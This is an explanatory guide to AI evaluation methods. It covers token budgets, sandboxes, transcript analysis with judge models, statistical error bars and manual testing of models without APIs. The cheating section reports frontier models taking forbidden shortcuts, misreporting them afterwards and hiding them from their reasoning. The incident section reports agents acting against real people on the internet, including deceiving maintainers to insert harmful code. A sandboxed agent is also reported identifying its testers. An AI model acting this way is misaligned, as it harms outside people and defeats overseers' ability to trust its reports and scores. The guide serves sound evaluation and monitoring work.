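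The study also compared token use with the time a human expert needs. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Token use grew much faster than human time, so a fixed budget cuts off the long tasks first. On one simulated attack, which takes an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a low limit can also hide progress between generations. A score obtained under a low limit is best read as a minimum and should be reported with that limit.

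### Sandboxes and finished products

Serious agent evaluations need more infrastructure than a quiz, which can run on a laptop with only a harness. Each team used to build much of this infrastructure for itself. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the infrastructure and links to open-source code where it exists. The guide has five layers, and a single researcher can adopt one without the others. The Evaluate layer covers the harness, and Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work. Connect sits between the researchers and the model providers so that the organisation can audit calls and control costs. Run covers the researcher's machine, data and computing power, and Scale covers hosting the largest open models on supercomputers.

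Inspect's own loop is convenient for comparing models, but few people outside a laboratory use it for work. They use products such as Claude Code, which have their own scaffold. Inspect can run such a product inside the sandbox through an agent bridge. The product sends requests as if to its usual API, and the bridge passes them to Inspect. Inspect then forwards them to the chosen model and logs the exchange. The tester can keep the dataset, the scorer and the limits while replacing the loop. The result applies to the model inside that version of the product, so the record should include the version number. The product may also compact conversations or start helper agents in ways the tester did not choose.

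A sandbox restricts what an agent can do, but the agent can still learn a good deal from inside it. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is a problem for confidentiality, and an agent that can tell who is testing it may also behave differently than it would with an ordinary customer.

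### Reading the transcript

A final score doesn't show whether the agent solved the task as intended. AISI mostly reports pass rates, such as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Agent tests also depend on many pieces of software, and if a bug in any of them makes a task unsolvable, the pass rate counts that as a failure by the model.

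The obvious remedy is to read the transcripts. A person who knows the subject can notice that an agent gave up because a password in the instructions was wrong, or that it found the answer in a file left there by mistake. A reader should sample successes as well as failures, because reading only the failures turns up faults that lower the score and misses those that raise it.

AISI's agent evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. People cannot read them all, but software can do part of the searching. Inspect Scout, an open-source companion to Inspect, runs scanners over the logs. Some scanners extract recorded facts, such as each command that failed or each point at which the agent's context was compacted. Others send passages to a judge model with a question, such as whether the agent refused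 the task. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the purpose as learning why an agent fails as well as how often.

American government evaluators work in much the same way. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI tools that the centre built to read transcripts and has used to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations. NIST expects such tools to become more valuable as evaluators ask how an agent solved a task as well as whether it did.

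The judge model can be wrong about a transcript just as it can about an answer, and the mistake may be harder to find when the transcript runs to several hundred pages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, recounts that investigators used other agents to search the records for harmful actions and acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) lists some ways a coding agent can spoil an analysis, such as parsing the data incorrectly, making unjustified assumptions or picking examples that suit a story. These errors are not visible in the finished summary, so Transluce has the agent write out its analysis as a plan that a person can check step by step.

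### Transect and a run of 13 million tokens

In October 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source package, built on Inspect Scout, for following a single long run from start to finish. The user first describes the family of evaluations and defines the activities of interest. Transect then numbers the agent's outputs in order, runs the scanners and puts the results on one timeline. A reader can see, for instance, that the agent switched from experiments to writing soon after a compaction, and click through to the relevant passage.

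*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it on a test of AI research. The evaluators had taken an unpublished machine learning paper by human authors, turned its question into a brief and asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in OpenClaw, to produce a finished manuscript. The agent had to find a way to detect when changes in incoming data were harming a model's accuracy, without raising the alarm over harmless changes. A main agent directed the work and launched helpers 79 times. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them by the helpers. A human operator sent 57 messages, mostly to sort out permissions and other practical obstacles.

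A judge model assigned one research activity to each of the main agent's 580 outputs. It labelled 56 as reflecting and only two as hypothesising. The agent also used few tokens to devise a solution, about 22,000 of the 14.5 million in the paper's breakdown, which uses a slightly different count from the headline figure. It used 7.8 million to review its own manuscript and 2.9 million to write it. Pilditch and colleagues could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references in public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented the reference, but somebody would have to look up all 18.

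The paper is cautious about concluding that the agent can write papers but doesn't have ideas. The evidence comes from one run on one task, and each output received only one label, so an idea that came up during debugging would count as debugging. The transcript may also be missing some of the thinking, or the scaffold may have given the agent little help with research.

The judge classified every output five times and was fairly consistent, giving the same label each time in 474 of 580 cases (81.7 per cent). But the judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent under test, and five readings by one model may share the same blind spot. The paper says that agreement does not establish that a label is correct. That would require comparison with labels from human experts, which were not available for this run.

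More broadly, Pilditch and colleagues warn that careless use of judge models ends up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims", because the analyst has so much freedom. The analyst must choose the judge, the wording of its instructions, the unit to classify (a single command or a whole chain of actions) and the statistics. Each choice can be defensible, yet together they can lead to a finding that nobody else would reach from the same transcript. For example, an analyst who wanted to show that the agent had ideas could allow several labels per output and would probably find more than two instances of hypothesising.

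Transect reduces the problem by storing the judge's instructions, inputs and answers, so a critic can examine the labels without running a new analysis. It doesn't stop an analyst from trying several sets of instructions and publishing the results of only one. A sensible precaution is to write down the categories and the choice of judge before looking at the results, and to report any later change.

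### Models that cheat

The strongest practical reason to read transcripts is that some agents get the right result by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI applied this definition to models that nobody had prompted to cheat, in cybersecurity tests where a model has to find a hidden string, called a flag, in a simulated system.

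All five models tried to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each of them, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports these rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

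For GPT-5.4, the figure is 67 of 475 runs. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

The rates are lower bounds, because the judge model that checked each run for cheating may have missed some. This monitor read the run's reasoning and actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples that people had already identified. Monitors most easily find the kinds of cheating their designers have thought of, so an unfamiliar shortcut is more likely to pass as honest work.

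Asking the model afterwards is not much help. The models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of that part of the analysis.

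An attempt to cheat changes a score only if it succeeds or uses up time and tokens the model could have used on the task. Suppose a model finds the flag in 40 of 100 runs, 6 of them by a forbidden shortcut. If the scorer checks only for the flag, the score is 40 per cent. If the tester counts the 6 runs as failures, it is 34 per cent. If the tester removes them, it is 34 out of 94, or about 36 per cent. Counting them as failures seems fairest when the rules were clear, since the model did not do the task as set. Removing them makes more sense if a fault in the test invited the shortcut. Either way, the report should give the number of affected runs and explain how the tester counted them.

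AISI has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains. That claim depends on the ability of people and monitors to recognise cheating. The review also slows the work down. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and AISI notes that it significantly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An incident on the open internet

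A week after AISI published the cheating study, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the data came from an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

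AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, so they did not break out of the sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it often did in such tests. Nobody had told the agents to keep their activity away from outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

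The agents' activity began on 25 July, but no alarm came until 28 July. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because the evaluation itself had no live monitoring. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The incident also damaged the experiment, because some of those 122 runs were not independent of one another. One agent left messages and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Testers normally start each run in a fresh sandbox so that one attempt cannot influence the next, but resetting the sandbox does not remove what an agent has left on the internet.

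AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most evaluation activity. It had tightened control over internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. Under the plans in its August report, evaluators would have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default, and the monitoring would be able to flag or block actions during a run. Designers would assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and would check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

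Even careful reading of the agents' reasoning might not have given enough warning. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in a follow-up study, Mythos 5 agreed that attacking its target would be harmful and then went ahead. This supports using controls that limit what an agent can reach, whatever reasons it gives.

Such controls make a test less like real use. A programmer's agent normally downloads packages and looks up documentation, and an attacker's agent would do the same. If the sandbox has no internet connection, the agent may fail because it lacks a tool it could otherwise download in seconds, and its score will understate what it can do outside the sandbox. An open connection is more realistic, but the agent may find a published solution and score well without the skill the test was meant to measure.

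Testers can compromise by installing the likely tools in advance, allowing connections to a short list of sites, or building copies of the services an agent would need. All of this takes work, and the copies will lack things that the real services have. A sandbox with the necessary packages and no internet is usually good enough for an ordinary coding test. It may not be enough to support a claim about what an attacker could achieve, and a low score from a closed sandbox offers little reassurance. AISI's cyber scores from before and after October may also differ because of the new controls, even for the same model and task.

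## How many runs does a trustworthy score need?

In the four-question quiz, the model got the heptagon question wrong on the first pass and right on the second. A tester who ran only one pass could have recorded either result, so part of any score is luck in how the model answers. The choice of questions also adds luck. If the quiz had asked about a pentagon instead, the model might have been right both times.

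Repeating the questions averages out random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen. Whether that matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider range of questions like them. The claim that a model is good at graduate-level science is about generalized accuracy, even if the evidence comes from 198 particular questions.

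Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their random variation comes from repeated runs and how much from the choice of questions. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic test, while adding new questions would reduce it more on the table problems.

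### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. Some models no longer let testers set the temperature.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model host processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely,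 the tiny difference that results can change which one is more likely, and the text may then continue differently.

Thinking Machines asked an open Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, although it was not fully optimised. An evaluator who runs an open model can accept slower runs in exchange for identical answers, but a customer of a commercial API usually has no control over how requests are batched.

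Even a perfectly repeatable score would not be a more trustworthy measure of ability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time. At temperature zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. In Miller's own example, this effect triples the variance between questions, which no number of repeats can reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

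### The margin of error on one score

When every mark is 0 or 1, the standard error of the accuracy has a simple formula, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 77 per cent of 198 questions right:

SE = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. Here that is about 6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 71 to 83 per cent. If the tester repeated the evaluation with many fresh sets of 198 questions, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the model's generalized accuracy. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

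Published error bars vary in the interval they show. Epoch AI's bars extend one standard error on each side of the score, so a reader who wants a 95 per cent interval has to roughly double their length.

### When more epochs stop helping

The variance of the marks is the average squared distance from their mean, and it has two parts. B is the variance between questions, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. W is the average variance within a question, which measures how much the marks change when the model answers the same question again. A question that the model always gets right adds nothing to W, while one that it gets right half the time has a variance of 0.25. With K epochs, the variance of the final score is

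(B + W / K) / n

More epochs reduce only W / K, so Miller recommends increasing K until W / K is much smaller than B. After that, further repeats barely change the standard error.

B and W have to come from data. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a pilot for Inspect Evals in which a model answers 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each. Suppose such a pilot gives a W of 0.060, and the questions' ten-attempt averages have a variance of 0.123. That variance includes a tenth of W, or 0.006, so B is 0.117. B and W add up to 0.177, the same as 0.77 × 0.23 in the previous example, so the simple formula already includes both kinds of luck when there is one answer per question.

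On the full set of 198 questions, these invented figures give the following 95 per cent margins, in percentage points:

| Epochs | Replies | Margin for generalized accuracy | Margin for benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | ±5.9 | ±3.4 |
| 2 | 396 | ±5.3 | ±2.4 |
| 4 | 792 | ±5.1 | ±1.7 |
| 16 | 3,168 | ±4.8 | ±0.9 |

The last column leaves out B because a claim about exactly these questions doesn't depend on chance in which questions were chosen. For a claim about science questions in general, there is little reason to run more than four epochs here, since even an infinite number would leave a margin of 4.8 points. Using 792 different questions for the same 792 replies would reduce the margin to 2.9 points, but GPQA Diamond doesn't have that many questions.

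Another model could need more repeats. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so W is twice B. Two epochs then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of epochs can cut it by more than two thirds. The number of repeats also varies in practice. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* documentation page specifies five attempts per question, while Epoch AI's code specifies 16.

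A common mistake is to treat all the replies as independent. With 3,168 replies, the simple formula would give a margin of 1.5 points instead of 4.8, as if the tester had used 3,168 different questions. Inspect avoided this mistake in the quiz by basing the standard error on four questions rather than eight replies. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, the intervals for individual models widened by a median factor of 4.1 when the analysis accounted for which trials shared a prompt and a game.

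### When questions come in groups

The formulas assume that the questions are drawn independently from the wider range of questions the tester cares about. Many benchmarks break this assumption. For example, a reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when problems share a template, using GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school maths problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95 per cent interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score in only 51 per cent of the draws.

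A textbook formula gives the approximate factor by which grouping widens the standard error:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates, so ten versions per template give a factor of about 2.8. That estimate comes from one small model, so other models may have a different ρ. For the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 of these tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

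Miller recommends calculating clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. The method needs a reasonable number of groups. Two repositories give almost no information about how much repositories differ, so the tester would have to take that figure from earlier results.

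### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 |
| A wrong | 8 | 32 |

A scores 80 per cent and B 74 per cent. An unpaired comparison uses only these two percentages and combines their standard errors:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.042

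The difference is therefore 6 points with a margin of 8.2. The interval runs from −2.2 to 14.2, so B could be the better model.

A paired comparison first subtracts B's mark from A's on each question. The result is +1 on the 20 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 8 that only B got right and 0 on the other 172. The mean is still 0.06. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

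28 / 200 − 0.06² = 0.1364

√(0.1364 / 200) ≈ 0.026

The margin of error falls to 5.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1, which favours A. A sign test, which uses only the 28 disagreements, supports the same conclusion. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen less than 4 per cent of the time.

Pairing helps because both models tend to find the same questions hard. An easy set of questions raises both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that shared luck. In general,

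Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance, Cov, which is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If they tended to succeed on different questions, the covariance would be negative and the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one.

The paired calculation needs each model's mark on every question, with identifiers to match the two sets. If there are several epochs, the tester averages each model's marks for a question before subtracting. Both models must have had the same version of the questions, and a question that lacks a mark for either model cannot be paired. An Inspect log contains these marks, but a pair of published percentages allows only the unpaired comparison. For readers who have only the percentages, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, drawn from many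 model pairs, that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example, they are 2.6 and 2.8 points.

Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than with a single score, because much of the variation left after subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question is random variation in their answers. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring about 50 per cent must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, if each model answers each problem once and the comparison is unpaired. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

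Miller reaches a similar conclusion about planning a test. With 198 questions, going from one epoch to ten reduces the gap that a tester would detect 80 per cent of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures are slightly off because they use 1/9 for the variance between questions for the difference, while Miller's stated assumptions give 1/12. The correct gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points, which makes the case for repeats slightly stronger.

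### Faults that repeats leave in place

Repeated runs make a score more precise, but they don't correct a biased scorer. Epoch AI ran Yi-34B-Chat 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got a mean of 15 per cent, although random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the scorer gave no marks for those questions.

A wrong answer key has the same effect. If five of the 198 keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97.5 per cent in every epoch, while a model that gives the five wrong answers in the key and gets the rest right scores 100. Pairing doesn't fix this, because a paired comparison still counts those five wrong answers in the second model's favour.

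A 48-item benchmark gives an imprecise score even if its scorer is perfect. A model that gets 37 items right scores 77 per cent, with a margin of about 12 points. If B and W are the same as in the earlier example, unlimited epochs would reduce the margin only to about 10 points. Such a test can reveal a large difference between two models, but it can't rank several good models that are a few points apart.

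### Can small benchmarks use the normal formula?

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages approach as samples grow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The formula also fails when a model gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain.

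The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies are reasonably compatible with the observed score. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84 to 100 per cent. For the 77 per cent score on 198 questions, it is 71 to 82 per cent, almost the same as before. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which studies passes that agents did not earn, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero.

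Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior, an assumption about which accuracies are plausible, and update it with the results. They accept that normal intervals are usually fine when their assumptions hold, but point out that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are no worse on large tests. A Bayesian result depends on the prior, and theirs treats all accuracies as equally plausible. When they simulated models that did not fit this assumption, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

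Wang is less strict about sample size and accepts the normal approximation above about 100 questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives some support to both Wang's view and the stricter one. For right-or-wrong marks on 15 items, an interval closely related to the normal one contained the true value 72 per cent of the time in the main tests and 86 per cent on real evaluation data. The Wilson interval contained it about 96 per cent of the time on both. At 100 items, the first interval still fell short in the main tests, at 91 per cent, but reached 95 per cent on the real data.

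There is little reason not to use the Wilson interval for a single pass with right-or-wrong marks, since common statistical software includes it. But it does not correct for grouped questions, and it does not directly fit marks averaged over several epochs, which can be fractions. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* proposes a Bayesian method for repeated attempts. With right-or-wrong marks and a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely, the method ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy, so a leaderboard could add its intervals without reordering the entries.

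In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST statisticians Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model, using 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST, this often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

Small samples are hardest to avoid in agent tests, where each task is expensive to build and run. Once models solve some of the tasks some of the time, a score on 50 tasks is as noisy as any other score on 50 items, even if the tasks are very hard. Wang considers the argument that a few very hard tasks are enough because nobody can solve them by guessing. This holds in an extreme case, such as a famous open problem in mathematics, where one success would be convincing. Wang suggests that smaller, harder tests will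 need to give more information per task than a pass or a fail, just as an interviewer learns from how a candidate reached an answer.

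## How is a model without an API tested by hand?

In 2025, people could use Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that spends a lot of computing power on each answer, only through the Gemini app. It had no API, so a harness could not send it questions. Epoch AI, a non-profit, tested it by hand on FrontierMath, its own benchmark of difficult maths problems. Four evaluators entered all 350 problems into the app over several days. Google commissioned the work, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains the method in an appendix, including the awkward decisions.

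### The Deep Think protocol

FrontierMath problems have short final answers, typically integers or exact expressions, so a computer can check them. When a model has an API, Epoch AI runs it in a scaffold with two tools, one for running Python code and one for submitting the answer as a small Python function. In the version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026 with a corrected set of problems, the model has to submit its answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at a million.

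The evaluators could have imitated this scaffold by copying code out of the chat, running it and pasting back the result. They decided against it because the scaffold mainly provides access to Python, and Deep Think could already run code inside the app. It could also search the web. Epoch AI therefore simply checked whether the model gave the right answer in the chat.

Epoch AI still wanted the answers as Python functions, because its grading software runs them. It tested prompts on the public problems from Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark. The final prompt asked Deep Think to explain its reasoning and finish with a function called answer() that returned the right type of object, such as an integer. Epoch AI found that the model did as well with this prompt as with the bare problem. But those tiers have only ten public problems, so if the format request had lowered accuracy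 by five percentage points, the expected loss over one pass would have been half a problem, too little to notice.

The evaluator sent each problem in a single prompt with no follow-up, saved the full text of the reply, put the Python code in a separate file and took a screenshot showing that Deep Think mode was on. A second evaluator checked the screenshots to make sure no problem had gone to the ordinary Gemini model by mistake, which would be hard to detect later. A screenshot cannot show which version of Deep Think was running on Google's servers.

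All but 12 of the problems were private, so the evaluators set Gemini not to store their data or use their conversations for training. The problems could still leak if Google didn't honour the setting, or if a model with web search put part of a problem into a search query.

When Deep Think did not reply, the evaluators tried again, up to ten times, and stopped at the first response. This rule is fair in that it doesn't let anyone choose the best of several answers. Nine problems still had no response after ten tries. Epoch AI does not report whether it counted these nine as wrong, or how many other problems needed a retry, which a subscriber would want to know.

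How those nine are treated hardly affects the main result. Deep Think scored 29 per cent on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or about 84 correct answers. If all nine were in those tiers and Epoch AI counted them as wrong, leaving them out would raise the score to 30 per cent. On the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, Deep Think solved five, or 10 per cent. If all nine were there instead, leaving them out would raise that score to 13 per cent. A harness could usually tell an empty answer from a failed request and treat them differently, but a person looking at a chat window often can't tell which one occurred.

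### Nineteen malformed answers

When Epoch AI ran the saved code, 19 answers had formatting errors. People then read these replies to see whether the model had still found the right answer.

| Fault | Answers | Correct when read by a person |
|---|---|---|
| No Python function | 10 | 4 |
| Two nearly identical functions, which did not copy out of the app as valid code | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong type of object | 2 | 2 |
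| Function with the wrong name | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 9 |

Epoch AI accepted all nine, eight in Tiers 1 to 3 and one in Tier 4. Under a strict rule, Deep Think would have scored about 26 per cent instead of 29 on Tiers 1 to 3, and 8 per cent instead of 10 on Tier 4.

Inspect's pattern scorers would have been stricter, since they give 0 for an answer in the wrong format. That makes sense if following the format is part of the task, but Epoch AI wanted to measure mathematical ability and had asked for Python only for its own convenience. A mathematician reading the chat would have accepted all nine answers. The six double functions failed partly because of how the app copied text.

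The leniency has weaknesses. Epoch AI decided to give credit after seeing the malformed answers, and it describes a manual check only for answers that had failed. Such a check can only raise a score. A person who knows the correct answer may also be too quick to find it in a long, muddled reply. To avoid this, one person could copy the final answer from each malformed reply without seeing the key, and another could compare it with the key.

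Comparisons with other models are also less certain. On the usual scaffold, a model can test its code before submitting, but it gets points only if it submits a correct answer. Deep Think had no submission tool, but a person gave its answers a second reading. Some of these differences favour Deep Think and others favour the other models, and the published figures aren't enough to tell how far they cancel out.

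The decision seems justified for a claim about maths, though it would have been wrong for a claim about how well Deep Think follows instructions. Epoch AI published the counts, so a reader who prefers the strict rule can subtract the nine answers. The 3-point change is also smaller than the margin of sampling error, which by the usual formula is about 5 points for a score of 29 per cent on 290 problems.

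### Later manual runs

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy this way on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, none of the three had an API the week before. The evaluators used a simple prompt in each web app and graded the results by hand. All three models could run code and search the web, which the benchmark permits because its problems are private and mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5 Pro came first, solving six of the 48 problems. Deep Think solved five, and a difference of one problem is far too small to show which model was better.

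GPT-5 Pro had an API by the time Epoch AI published the comparison, but Deep Think took longer. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, it first became available outside the app with a major upgrade to a later version, Gemini 3 Deep Think. Even then, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported that developers and researchers had to sign up for an early access programme to use the API. Manual runs are therefore often a way to get results in the weeks or months before a model can be tested through an API.

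A model may also have an API that doesn't work well enough. In January 2026, requests from Epoch AI's scaffold to GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out, meaning the connection ended before the answer arrived. Epoch AI ran the model on the ChatGPT website while it worked on the timeouts. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31 per cent, compared with a previous best of 19 per cent. No model had solved four of the 15 before.

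During that run, Epoch AI found faults in two of the problems. It corrected them and also changed the earlier scores of GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2, which had lost credit they deserved too. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems commented on GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions. One of them, Jay Pantone, judged the solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, which the automatic score doesn't show.

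By May 2026, a system tested through a chat window could be a team of agents. The AI co-mathematician, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, normally discusses a research problem with its user, splits the work among agents and writes a long report. For the test, its developers made a mode that skips the discussion, accepts no further input and returns one final answer. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could not see the problems or the system's work. This protects the benchmark better than sending the problems to the developers would.

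The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), a record at the time, compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, with no limit on tokens or model calls, so the system probably cost more to run than the models it beat. The score also applies only to the special mode. A mathematician who answers the system's questions along the way might get better or worse results.

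University researchers also test models through web interfaces, often with fewer controls. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models in October 2025 through Perplexity, a search product that lets users choose a model from a menu. The researchers could submit questions and images to all four models in the same way. But the interface didn't show the model version, the temperature or the system prompt, and the researchers did not explicitly turn off web search, so a model may have looked up material about the exam while answering. The researchers disclosed all this, as well as the fact that they ran each condition only once.

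*A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026) used web interfaces for text-only physics questions and partly automated methods for questions with images. The text prompt imitated a student with homework, while the image prompt told the model that it was an expert physics professor. The researchers argue that the interface makes little difference if testers standardise the prompts and start afresh for each question. But their own prompts differed between text and image questions, so a gap between the two scores could come partly from the prompt.

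### A procedure for testing by hand

The following procedure combines Epoch AI's precautions with a few that would have helped in these other studies.

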